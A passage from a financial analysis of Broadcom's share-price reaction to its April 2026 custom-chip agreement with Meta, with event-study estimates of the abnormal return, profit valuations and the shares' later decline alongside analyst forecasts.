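| Malik (2026), in *Why Did AVGO Stock Jump Over 3% In After-Hours Trading Today?* | 3.2% | About $393 (calculated) |
| Parameter | 3.34% | $393.50 |
| Babu, for Reuters | 3.5% | About $394 (calculated) |

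These prices lie within about $2 of one another, so the reports don't conflict. Babu's 3.5% is simply the highest reading.

When regular trading opened on 15 April, Broadcom's shares were at $389.88, 2.4% above the previous close but below every price quoted the evening before. They dipped to $385.57 during the day and closed at $396.72. Of the total gain of $15.94 per share, $9.10 had come by the open, and the other $6.84 came while technology shares were rising generally. On 16 April the shares gained another 0.4% and closed at $398.47.

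Investors traded 29.6 million Broadcom shares on 15 April, 27% more than the daily average for the month so far, but fewer than on 7, 8 or 10 April.

### Subtracting the market

To separate the effect of news from everything else that moves a share price, economists use an event study. They choose a period around the news, estimate how the share would have moved without it, and call the remainder the abnormal return:

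**abnormal return = actual return − expected return**

The simplest method uses a market index's return as the expected return. On 15 April, the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, rose 1.6% and the Philadelphia semiconductor index rose 0.2%, according to Briefing.com's *S&P 500 notches record highs on continued mega-cap strength* (2026). Broadcom's abnormal return was therefore about 2.6 percentage points against the Nasdaq, or 4.0 against the semiconductor index.

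Converting this into dollars requires the number of shares. Broadcom's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) for the winter quarter listed 4.735 billion on 27 February, and the next *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026) listed 4.758 billion on 29 May. With about 4.75 billion shares in mid-April, Broadcom was worth $1.81 trillion before the announcement, so each percentage point equaled about $18 billion.

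| Benchmark | Its return on 15 April | Broadcom's abnormal return (points) | Value (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | 0.2% | 4.0 | 72 |
| S&P 500 | 0.8% | 3.4 | 61 |
| Nvidia | 1.2% | 3.0 | 54 |
| Nasdaq Composite | 1.6% | 2.6 | 47 |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | 2.1% | 2.1 | 38 |

Other chip shares were a poor comparison for Broadcom's that day because several fell for reasons largely unrelated to the company. ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, fell 2.4% after lowering its guidance for the second quarter. KLA, another equipment maker, lost 2.7%, and the memory company Sandisk lost 5.6%.

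Software companies led the market instead, and a large software fund gained 4.4%. Software also made up 32% of Broadcom's revenue in the quarter that ended in early May, according to a transcript from VectorShift. A benchmark of 68% chip shares and 32% software shares would have risen about 1.5%, leaving Broadcom an abnormal return of 2.6 percentage points. Using the Nasdaq as the benchmark gives the same result, so $47 billion is a better estimate than $72 billion.

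That estimate may still be too high, because a more careful event study would also account for how strongly a share usually reacts to the market. Assuming Broadcom typically moves 1.5% when the Nasdaq moves 1%, its expected return would be 2.4% and its abnormal return 1.8 points, or $32 billion.

### How much one day can show

Broadcom's shares often move by several per cent without a major announcement. Options Analysis Suite's *AVGO Options History* (2026) puts their annualised volatility over the 20 trading days to 14 April at 48.1%, which implies a typical daily swing of about 3% (48.1% divided by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year). The rise on 15 April was only 1.4 times that. Stock Alarm's prices show gains at least as large on seven of the previous 58 trading days, including three of the six just before the announcement.

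A share's total volatility includes the market's, so a fairer test compares the abnormal return with its own usual swings. Stock Alarm has daily prices for Broadcom and Nvidia over the same 58 days. The gap between their daily returns had a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points, and on 15 April Broadcom's return was 3.0 points higher than Nvidia's. Broadcom had beaten Nvidia by at least that much on only three of the 58 days. One was 27 February, when Nvidia fell more than 4%. The other two, 5 March and 7 April, followed important news from Broadcom.

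The announcement therefore probably lifted the shares, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Statisticians commonly allow two standard deviations either way, which is four points here. With an estimate of 2.6 points, the effect could be anywhere from −1.4 to 6.6 points, or from a loss of $25 billion to a gain of $119 billion.

The comparison with Nvidia also depends on the period chosen. On 14 April, before the announcement, Nvidia rose 3.8% and Broadcom only 0.3%. Over 14 and 15 April together, Nvidia gained 5.0% and Broadcom 4.5%, so some of Broadcom's rise on 15 April may have been a delayed response to whatever had lifted Nvidia. Broadcom's small rise on 14 April also makes a leak unlikely, since anyone who knew about the deal would have been buying its shares.

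Prices at the open on 15 April give a cleaner measure, because less had happened since the announcement. Nvidia opened three cents above its previous close, while Broadcom opened 2.4% higher, a gain of $43 billion that is close to the Nasdaq-based estimate. This is a single observation, but together with the full-day figures it makes a real effect of about $45 billion more believable.

### The gain against the likely profit

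The full gain in Broadcom's market value, $76 billion, was as large as a high estimate of its total revenue from three gigawatts of MTIA chips. Only the profit from that revenue would belong to shareholders, and it would come later.

Broadcom has not published its profit on Meta's chips, so any estimate needs assumptions. The calculation below uses these:

- Revenue is $11.5 billion, $17.5 billion or $25 billion per gigawatt, which covers most of the published estimates for Broadcom's chips and networking.
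- Operating profit is 50% of revenue. Broadcom's whole semiconductor division earned 62% in the quarter to early May, but custom chips have lower margins.
- Tax takes 16% of the profit, the rate Broadcom gave for its 2026 fiscal year.
- The profit arrives 2.2 years after the announcement on average, and investors discount it by 10% a year.

| Revenue per gigawatt | Value of the profit on 1 GW | Value of the profit on 3 GW |
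|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | $4 billion | $12 billion |
| $17.5 billion | $6 billion | $18 billion |
| $25 billion | $9 billion | $26 billion |

In the most generous case, where Meta's order earned the division's full 62% margin, the profit on three gigawatts would be worth $32 billion, about two-thirds of $47 billion. Investors also did not know about the three gigawatts in April, because Hock Tan did not give that figure until June.

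At the middle revenue figure, Meta would have to buy about eight gigawatts to justify a gain of $47 billion, and more if some arrived after 2028. Meta might well buy that much over a decade. If it bought two gigawatts a year from Broadcom indefinitely, starting in 2028, Broadcom would earn $14.7 billion a year after tax on the same assumptions. In April 2026, that stream of profit would have been worth roughly $130 billion. If the announcement had raised investors' estimate of the chance of such purchases from 55% to 91%, they would have added $47 billion to Broadcom's value.

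A jump of 36 points is a lot for an announcement that extended Broadcom's existing work supplying Meta's chips. The most plausible way to justify the gain in terms of future profit is that investors also drew conclusions about Broadcom's other customers. In March, 24/7 Wall St. (2026) described an "ongoing concern" that customers were backing away from custom chips, and a large new commitment from Meta was evidence against that concern. If we also assume that Broadcom's AI business made up $1.2 trillion of its $1.81 trillion value, investors needed to raise their estimate of that business by only 4% to add $47 billion.

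Enthusiasm may also explain some of the rise. Malik reported that sentiment among small investors on the social network Stocktwits had been "extremely bullish" since the start of the previous week, and that traders were watching for the shares to pass $400. On 15 April, investors bought about 319,000 call options, which gain value when the share rises. That was three times as many as the day before, while trading in put options, which gain value when the share falls, rose only 40%. The surge fits a bet on further gains, but traders who have bet against a share also buy calls to protect themselves, and every option bought has a seller.

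### What investors already knew

A share price should react only to the part of an announcement that investors didn't expect, and they had good reason to expect much of this one. On the earnings call of 4 March, Tan defended Meta's chip programme and said that Meta was aiming for "multiple gigawatts" of custom chips, as SiliconANGLE reported. Investors knew its rough scale six weeks before the deal. The announcement added a commitment to a first gigawatt and plans through 2029.

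Broadcom's shares were up 5% in the evening after that call, according to 24/7 Wall St. They closed 4.8% higher on 5 March, their heaviest trading day between 20 January and 16 April. Tan had also presented results and raised expectations for 2027, so his remarks on Meta can explain only part of the gain. By 30 March, the shares had fallen 12% from their 5 March close, to $293.41. Nvidia's shares fell 10% over the same period, which suggests that most of Broadcom's decline came from a general sell-off in AI shares rather than new doubts about the company.

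The recovery was much larger than the reaction to the Meta deal. Broadcom ended March at $309.51 and rose 23% in the first two weeks of April, adding about $338 billion to its value before the companies announced the deal. Nvidia rose 13%, so a little over half of Broadcom's gain could reflect a general rise in AI shares. Hopes of an end to the war in Iran were helping the whole market, and the S&P 500 reached a record on 15 April.

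| Date | Broadcom's close | Change | Nvidia's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | $309.51 | +5.5% | +5.6% |
| 1 April | $313.49 | +1.3% | +0.8% |
| 2 April | $314.55 | +0.3% | +0.9% |
| 6 April | $314.43 | 0.0% | +0.1% |
| 7 April | $333.97 | +6.2% | +0.3% |
| 8 April | $350.63 | +5.0% | +2.2% |
| 9 April | $354.91 | +1.2% | +1.0% |
| 10 April | $371.55 | +4.7% | +2.6% |
| 13 April | $379.75 | +2.2% | +0.4% |
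| 14 April | $380.78 | +0.3% | +3.8% |
| 15 April | $396.72 | +4.2% | +1.2% |
| 16 April | $398.47 | +0.4% | −0.3% |

The clearest reaction to a customer announcement came on 7 April, the first trading day after Broadcom disclosed its agreements with Google and Anthropic. Broadcom's shares rose 6.2%, adding $93 billion in market value, while Nvidia's barely moved. Relative to Nvidia's return, the rise was twice that of 15 April. The difference is reasonable because Google is a much larger customer and Anthropic's expansion alone covered 3.5 gigawatts.

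Those agreements may also have raised expectations of a deal with Meta, because Google's willingness to commit to Broadcom for several more generations of chips made Meta's continued commitment more likely. Broadcom's share price on 14 April may already have included part of the Meta deal's value, in which case the reaction on 15 April would understate that value. Nobody can measure that part, because Google's and Anthropic's own orders raised the price at the same time.

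Broadcom's shares also rose when it signed a deal with OpenAI in October 2025 (Bass and Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI-Broadcom agreement sends shares of chipmaker soaring*). That deal was for OpenAI's first custom chip, so it brought Broadcom work that hadn't existed before. Meta, by contrast, already had several generations of MTIA planned, and much of the April announcement confirmed that Broadcom would help build them.

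### Why Nvidia did not fall

Nvidia's shares also rose on 15 April, by 1.2% from $196.51 to $198.87, even though Meta's own chips could take work from its GPUs. It was their eleventh daily gain in a row. They did slightly worse than the Nasdaq and slightly better than chip shares, so whether Nvidia's abnormal return was positive or negative depends on the benchmark.

The order was too small to have a visible effect on Nvidia's share price. Suppose every gigawatt of MTIA cost Nvidia a full $40 billion of sales, half of which it would have kept as profit after tax. Three gigawatts would then cost it $60 billion of profit, worth about $49 billion in April 2026 at the discount rate used above. Nvidia was worth about $4.8 trillion, so the loss would be 1% of its value, or 0.3% for the one gigawatt in the announcement. Nvidia's shares typically moved about 2.4% a day that spring, so a loss of either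 size would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily movement.

Investors may also have expected total demand to grow fast enough for both Broadcom and Nvidia. Meta's large order from Nvidia in February supported that expectation. In the April announcement, Meta wrote that it matches each workload to the most suitable chip, so ordering more of one kind does not necessarily mean ordering less of another.

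Growing demand is a good reason for Nvidia's investors not to worry, but there is little sign that they learned about that demand from this announcement. If the deal had convinced them that Meta would spend more on AI than they expected, Nvidia's shares should have opened higher the next morning. Instead, the shares opened almost exactly where they had closed, then rose later in the day along with the rest of the technology sector.

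Meta's share price gave no sign that investors expected a larger budget or a large saving. Most reports had the shares flat after hours, while Malik's had them up 0.5%. On 15 April they rose 1.4%, from $662.49 to $671.58, according to Stock Alarm. Briefing.com reported 1.6%, using a price $1.52 above that close. Either way, Meta did no better than the Nasdaq. Its 4.4% rise on 14 April came before the announcement.

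A saving would have been hard to see in Meta's share price in any case. Meta had about 2.5 billion shares and was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. Bank of America later estimated the saving in 2027 at $8.5 billion, which is 0.5% of that value.

Broadcom's shares rose even though its investors had seen the same roadmap in March and heard the same call as Nvidia's investors. That counts against the remaining explanation, that Nvidia's price already reflected competition from MTIA.

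The two reactions are consistent if the news was mainly about who would build Meta's chips. Nvidia loses the same sales whether Meta's design partner is Broadcom, MediaTek or Marvell, so its investors learned little that affected them. The choice mattered more to Broadcom's investors, who had worried for months that customers would move to other suppliers. Meta had now publicly committed to Broadcom for more than a gigawatt of chips.

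## What happened to Broadcom's shares and forecasts afterwards?

Broadcom's shares rose to a record in early June 2026, but by early December they had fallen to about $318, 16% below their price before the Meta deal was announced. They fell even though the company's quarterly AI revenue had more than tripled in a year. The largest falls were reactions to news that was not about Meta. Meta accounts for roughly a tenth of the AI revenue that Broadcom forecasts for its next two fiscal years.

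### From a record to below the April price

Broadcom's shares closed at $479.23 on 3 June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Sinks 14% on Soft AI Chip Outlook Despite Earnings Beat* (2026). Little of their rise since 14 April looks like a delayed response to the Meta deal. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that the shares gained 15% in the two weeks before Broadcom's June results, after its rival Marvell had reported strong results. That implies a price of about $417 in the second half of May, so nearly two-thirds of the rise came in those two weeks.

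Broadcom published its results on the evening of 3 June. The next day the shares fell 12.59% to $418.91, their steepest one-day fall in over a year, according to Star-Telegram's *Broadcom CEO unnerves AI backers*. The company lost about $286 billion of market value, nearly four times its gain on the day after the Meta announcement.

A slower decline followed. On 18 August the shares closed at $380.00, 78 cents below their price before the deal (Griffin, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Trading Down 4.6%*). They lost almost 5% on 14 September (Ryder, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Down 4.8%*) and were at $322.23 by 2 November (Byerly, 2026, *Broadcom (NASDAQ:AVGO) Shares Up 3.1%*). *摩根士丹利AI芯片首选换博通 估值仅10倍潜力巨大* (中财网, 2026) gives the latest price, which is approximate.

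| Date | Share price | Change since 14 April |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | $380.78 | |
| 3 June | $479.23 | +26% |
| 4 June | $418.91 | +10% |
| 9 June | $396.60 | +4% |
| 18 August | $380.00 | −0.2% |
| 11 September | $361.99 | −5% |
| 2 November | $322.23 | −15% |
| 30 November | $327.08 | −14% |
| Early December | About $318 | −16% |

The June fall in Broadcom's shares was mostly specific to the company. On the morning of 4 June, when its shares were down 14%, AMD's were down 4% and Intel's 3%. Neither AMD nor Intel had published any news, so their falls may also have been a reaction to Broadcom's results. Nvidia's shares held up relatively well.

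The later decline is harder to explain. Wheatley reports that by 2 September Broadcom's shares had gained 6% since the start of the year, half as much as the S&P 500. By early December they were down 8% for the year. Some of this weakness was specific to Broadcom, but investors had also become more cautious about AI in general. On 13 November, IT-Times' *Broadcom im Fokus* (2026) reported an analyst's large cut to his price target and linked investors' caution to scepticism about AI.

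Nvidia's valuation also points to doubts about the whole sector. At the end of November, Broadcom's shares traded at 10.7 times the earnings per share that Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley expected for 2028, while Nvidia's traded at only 7.1 times, according to *Morgan Stanley Dethrones Nvidia, Names Broadcom Its Top Chip Pick* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia had its own problems, including a management shake-up and its exposure to China. Still, greater faith in GPU forecasts was clearly not leading investors to abandon custom chips.

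### Results and forecasts

Broadcom's AI revenue was $8.4 billion in its first fiscal quarter, $10.8 billion in its second and $16.7 billion in its third, which ended on 2 August. The third-quarter figure was 221% higher than a year earlier. Total revenue rose 86% to $29.6 billion.

Broadcom expects fourth-quarter AI revenue of $21.7 billion and total revenue of $34.8 billion. It will publish the results on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026).

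In June, Hock Tan repeated his forecast of more than $100 billion of AI revenue for fiscal 2027. In September he raised it to about $115 billion and raised his fiscal 2026 forecast from $56 billion to $58 billion. He also forecast $230 billion for fiscal 2028, with profit of more than $30 per share. Broadcom does not intend to update these forecasts every quarter.

### Why the shares fell while revenue tripled

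Investors had already priced in a lot of growth by the time Broadcom reported its second quarter in June. The shares were up 38% for the year, so good results were not enough to satisfy them. 24/7 Wall St. said revenue of $22.19 billion beat the average forecast of $22.13 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom revenue miss stuns Wall Street, and its stock sinks after-hours* (2026) called it a miss.

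SiliconANGLE reports that the shares fell a little at first and much further after Tan declined to raise the AI forecast, so revenue was probably not the main problem. According to StockStory's *Why Broadcom AVGO stock is trading lower today* (2026), the dominant view among analysts was that the shares lacked a new reason to rise, not that demand for AI had collapsed.

Investors may also have disliked Tan's decision to supply only chips. Broadcom had said it would provide complete AI systems, according to the Miami Herald. Without the other equipment, Broadcom gets less revenue from each gigawatt. But it would have had to buy much of that equipment from other companies and resell it, probably at a low margin, so profit should fall less than revenue.

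Tan raised the forecast in September, but the shares still slipped almost 2% that evening. Broadcom's fourth-quarter revenue forecast was 0.7% below what analysts expected. Tan complained on the call, "Whatever I tell you, you guys go on and bring a bigger number," according to StatementDog's transcript.

The new forecast for fiscal 2027 also implied a sharp slowdown. AI revenue grew 54% from the second quarter to the third, and Broadcom expects it to grow 30% in the fourth. From there, growth of about 12% a quarter would be enough to reach the forecast of $115 billion, which Tan called conservative. Growth would then have to pick up to about 23% a quarter to reach $230 billion the year after.

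### Lower margins

Broadcom's overall gross margin is falling as custom chips, which have lower margins, make up more of its sales. It was 75% in the third quarter, down 2.1 points from the second. The company expects 73% in the fourth quarter, compared with 78% a year earlier.

Tan told analysts to focus on operating margin instead of gross margin, because operating margin also subtracts research and administrative expenses. Operating margin rose to 67.9% in the third quarter because revenue grew much faster than those expenses. Operating expenses are now only about 7% of revenue, so reducing that share further can't raise the margin much more.

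A rough calculation suggests that Tan's argument still holds up. It assumes that AI revenue reaches $230 billion in fiscal 2028, Broadcom's other sales stay at their expected fourth-quarter level, and operating expenses grow by 20% a year. If the semiconductor division kept its 67% gross margin, Broadcom's overall gross margin would fall to about 70% and its operating margin would be around 65%. The company would earn roughly $31 per share after tax but before interest, in line with Tan's forecast. If the division's margin dropped to 60%, profit would be about $28 per share.

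A seven-point fall in the division's margin would thus cut the profit by about a tenth. But the shares have fallen by a third since 3 June, so investors must have larger worries than margins.

### A few very large customers

Anthropic and OpenAI account for most of the gigawatts in Broadcom's plans. On the September call, Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how much say the two companies have in choosing their chips. They often rely on cloud providers for buildings, power and money, and some of those providers have ties to Nvidia. Tan conceded that Anthropic and OpenAI use other companies' data centres for now, but he expects them to run their own in the long term. This only partly answers Arya's question, because Broadcom's forecasts cover just the next two years.

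Arya also asked why Google, which said it was short of supply, was not taking more chips from Broadcom. Analysts have forecast that Broadcom's share of TPU revenue will fall from about 95% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Google uses more suppliers.

A press report in November made this risk more concrete. Google reportedly plans to order about a million fewer TPU 8i chips from Broadcom in 2027, a cut of one fifth, and Broadcom's shares fell 11% (Seyfferth, 2026, *Google soll 2027 ein Fünftel weniger Broadcom-Chips bestellen*).

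The 11% fall in Broadcom's shares cut its market value by roughly $170 billion. Even assuming Broadcom received $20,000 for each TPU, a million TPUs would bring in $20 billion of revenue and about $8 billion of profit after tax. If Google bought a million fewer every year forever, the lost profit would be worth about $84 billion today at a discount rate of 10%. Investors must therefore have feared deeper cuts, or similar cuts by other customers, unless part of the fall had another cause. The gain after the Meta announcement in April was also larger than the order alone could justify.

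### What the analysts think

Most analysts still recommend the shares. According to 中财网, 33 of 43 rate them a strong buy, with an average price target of about $516. After the June fall, Citi saw a buying opportunity, Jefferies raised its target to $550 and Wells Fargo kept its own at $545, but Macquarie downgraded the shares to neutral.

On 30 November Moore replaced Nvidia with Broadcom as his top choice among chip companies and set a price target of $505. He argued that Broadcom was well placed in both the short and the long term, and that its shares were more attractive after recently underperforming. He assumes that Google will provide less than 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027, so other customers could make up for some lost Google orders. Broadcom also has little exposure to China or to Chinese models with downloadable weights. 金融界's *摩根士丹利将博通列为半导体行业首选股，取代英伟达，目标价505美元* (2026) reports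 that Moore does not think custom chips are necessarily better than GPUs, but considers Google's TPU competitive enough to hold its market share.

The shares closed 2.3% higher that day. EconoTimes also reported that the Philadelphia semiconductor index rose 4.69% on 30 November, so Moore's recommendation may not have been the main reason for Broadcom's gain.

JPMorgan expects Broadcom's AI revenue to reach $125 billion in the new fiscal year, $10 billion above the company's own forecast, according to 4investors' *Broadcom Aktie* (2026).

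Sceptical analysts have mostly lowered their price targets. EconoTimes reports that Goldman Sachs cut its target from $540 to $460 and UBS from $470 to $425, but both kept their buy ratings. Analysts often adjust their targets after the price has moved, so an average target 62% above the share price is weak evidence that the shares are cheap.

Even Moore sees a serious risk to the sector, because he thinks shortages of land and electricity will limit growth more than chip supply will. If he is right, customers without finished buildings may postpone their orders, so Broadcom's secured manufacturing capacity will not guarantee its revenue.

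The share price shows how much investors doubt the forecasts. If Broadcom earned $30 per share in fiscal 2028 and investors then paid 20 times that profit, the shares would cost $600. Discounted at 10% a year for two years, that is almost $500 today, close to Moore's target. The closing price of $327 on 30 November would fit a profit of only about $20 per share, or a profit of $30 that investors did not expect to last.

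### How much of the forecast rests on Meta

Broadcom has not lowered its expectations for Meta. In September, Tan said that the partnership "remains on track" and kept to the 3 gigawatts through 2028. But Meta makes up a smaller part of Broadcom's plans than it did in June, because Anthropic's total grew by 10 gigawatts and Meta's did not grow. The results on 9 December may show whether the MTIA shipments Tan expected in the fourth quarter began on time.

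The table estimates Meta's share of the forecast AI revenue. It assumes Broadcom delivers 0.5 gigawatts evenly over the second half of 2027 and another 2.5 gigawatts evenly over 2028. Because Broadcom's fiscal year ends around the start of November, about 0.3 gigawatts would be delivered in fiscal 2027, 2.3 in fiscal 2028 and the rest later.

| Revenue per gigawatt | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028 | Both years |
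|---|---|---|---|
| $11.5 billion | $4 billion (3%) | $26 billion (11%) | $30 billion (9%) |
| $17.5 billion | $6 billion (5%) | $39 billion (17%) | $45 billion (13%) |
| $25 billion | $8 billion (7%) | $56 billion (24%) | $65 billion (19%) |

The first row uses the revenue per gigawatt that Broadcom's forecasts imply, so it fits them best. At a higher price, the forecasts would cover fewer gigawatts, and Meta would probably receive less than its full 3 gigawatts in time. About a tenth is therefore the most reasonable estimate, and a fifth is close to the upper limit.

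If half of Broadcom's revenue from Meta became operating profit, Meta would contribute $2 to $5 of the $30 per share that Tan forecasts for fiscal 2028. Most of that contribution depends on orders Meta has not yet placed. The gigawatt it has ordered accounts for 3–7% of Broadcom's forecast AI revenue for the two years.
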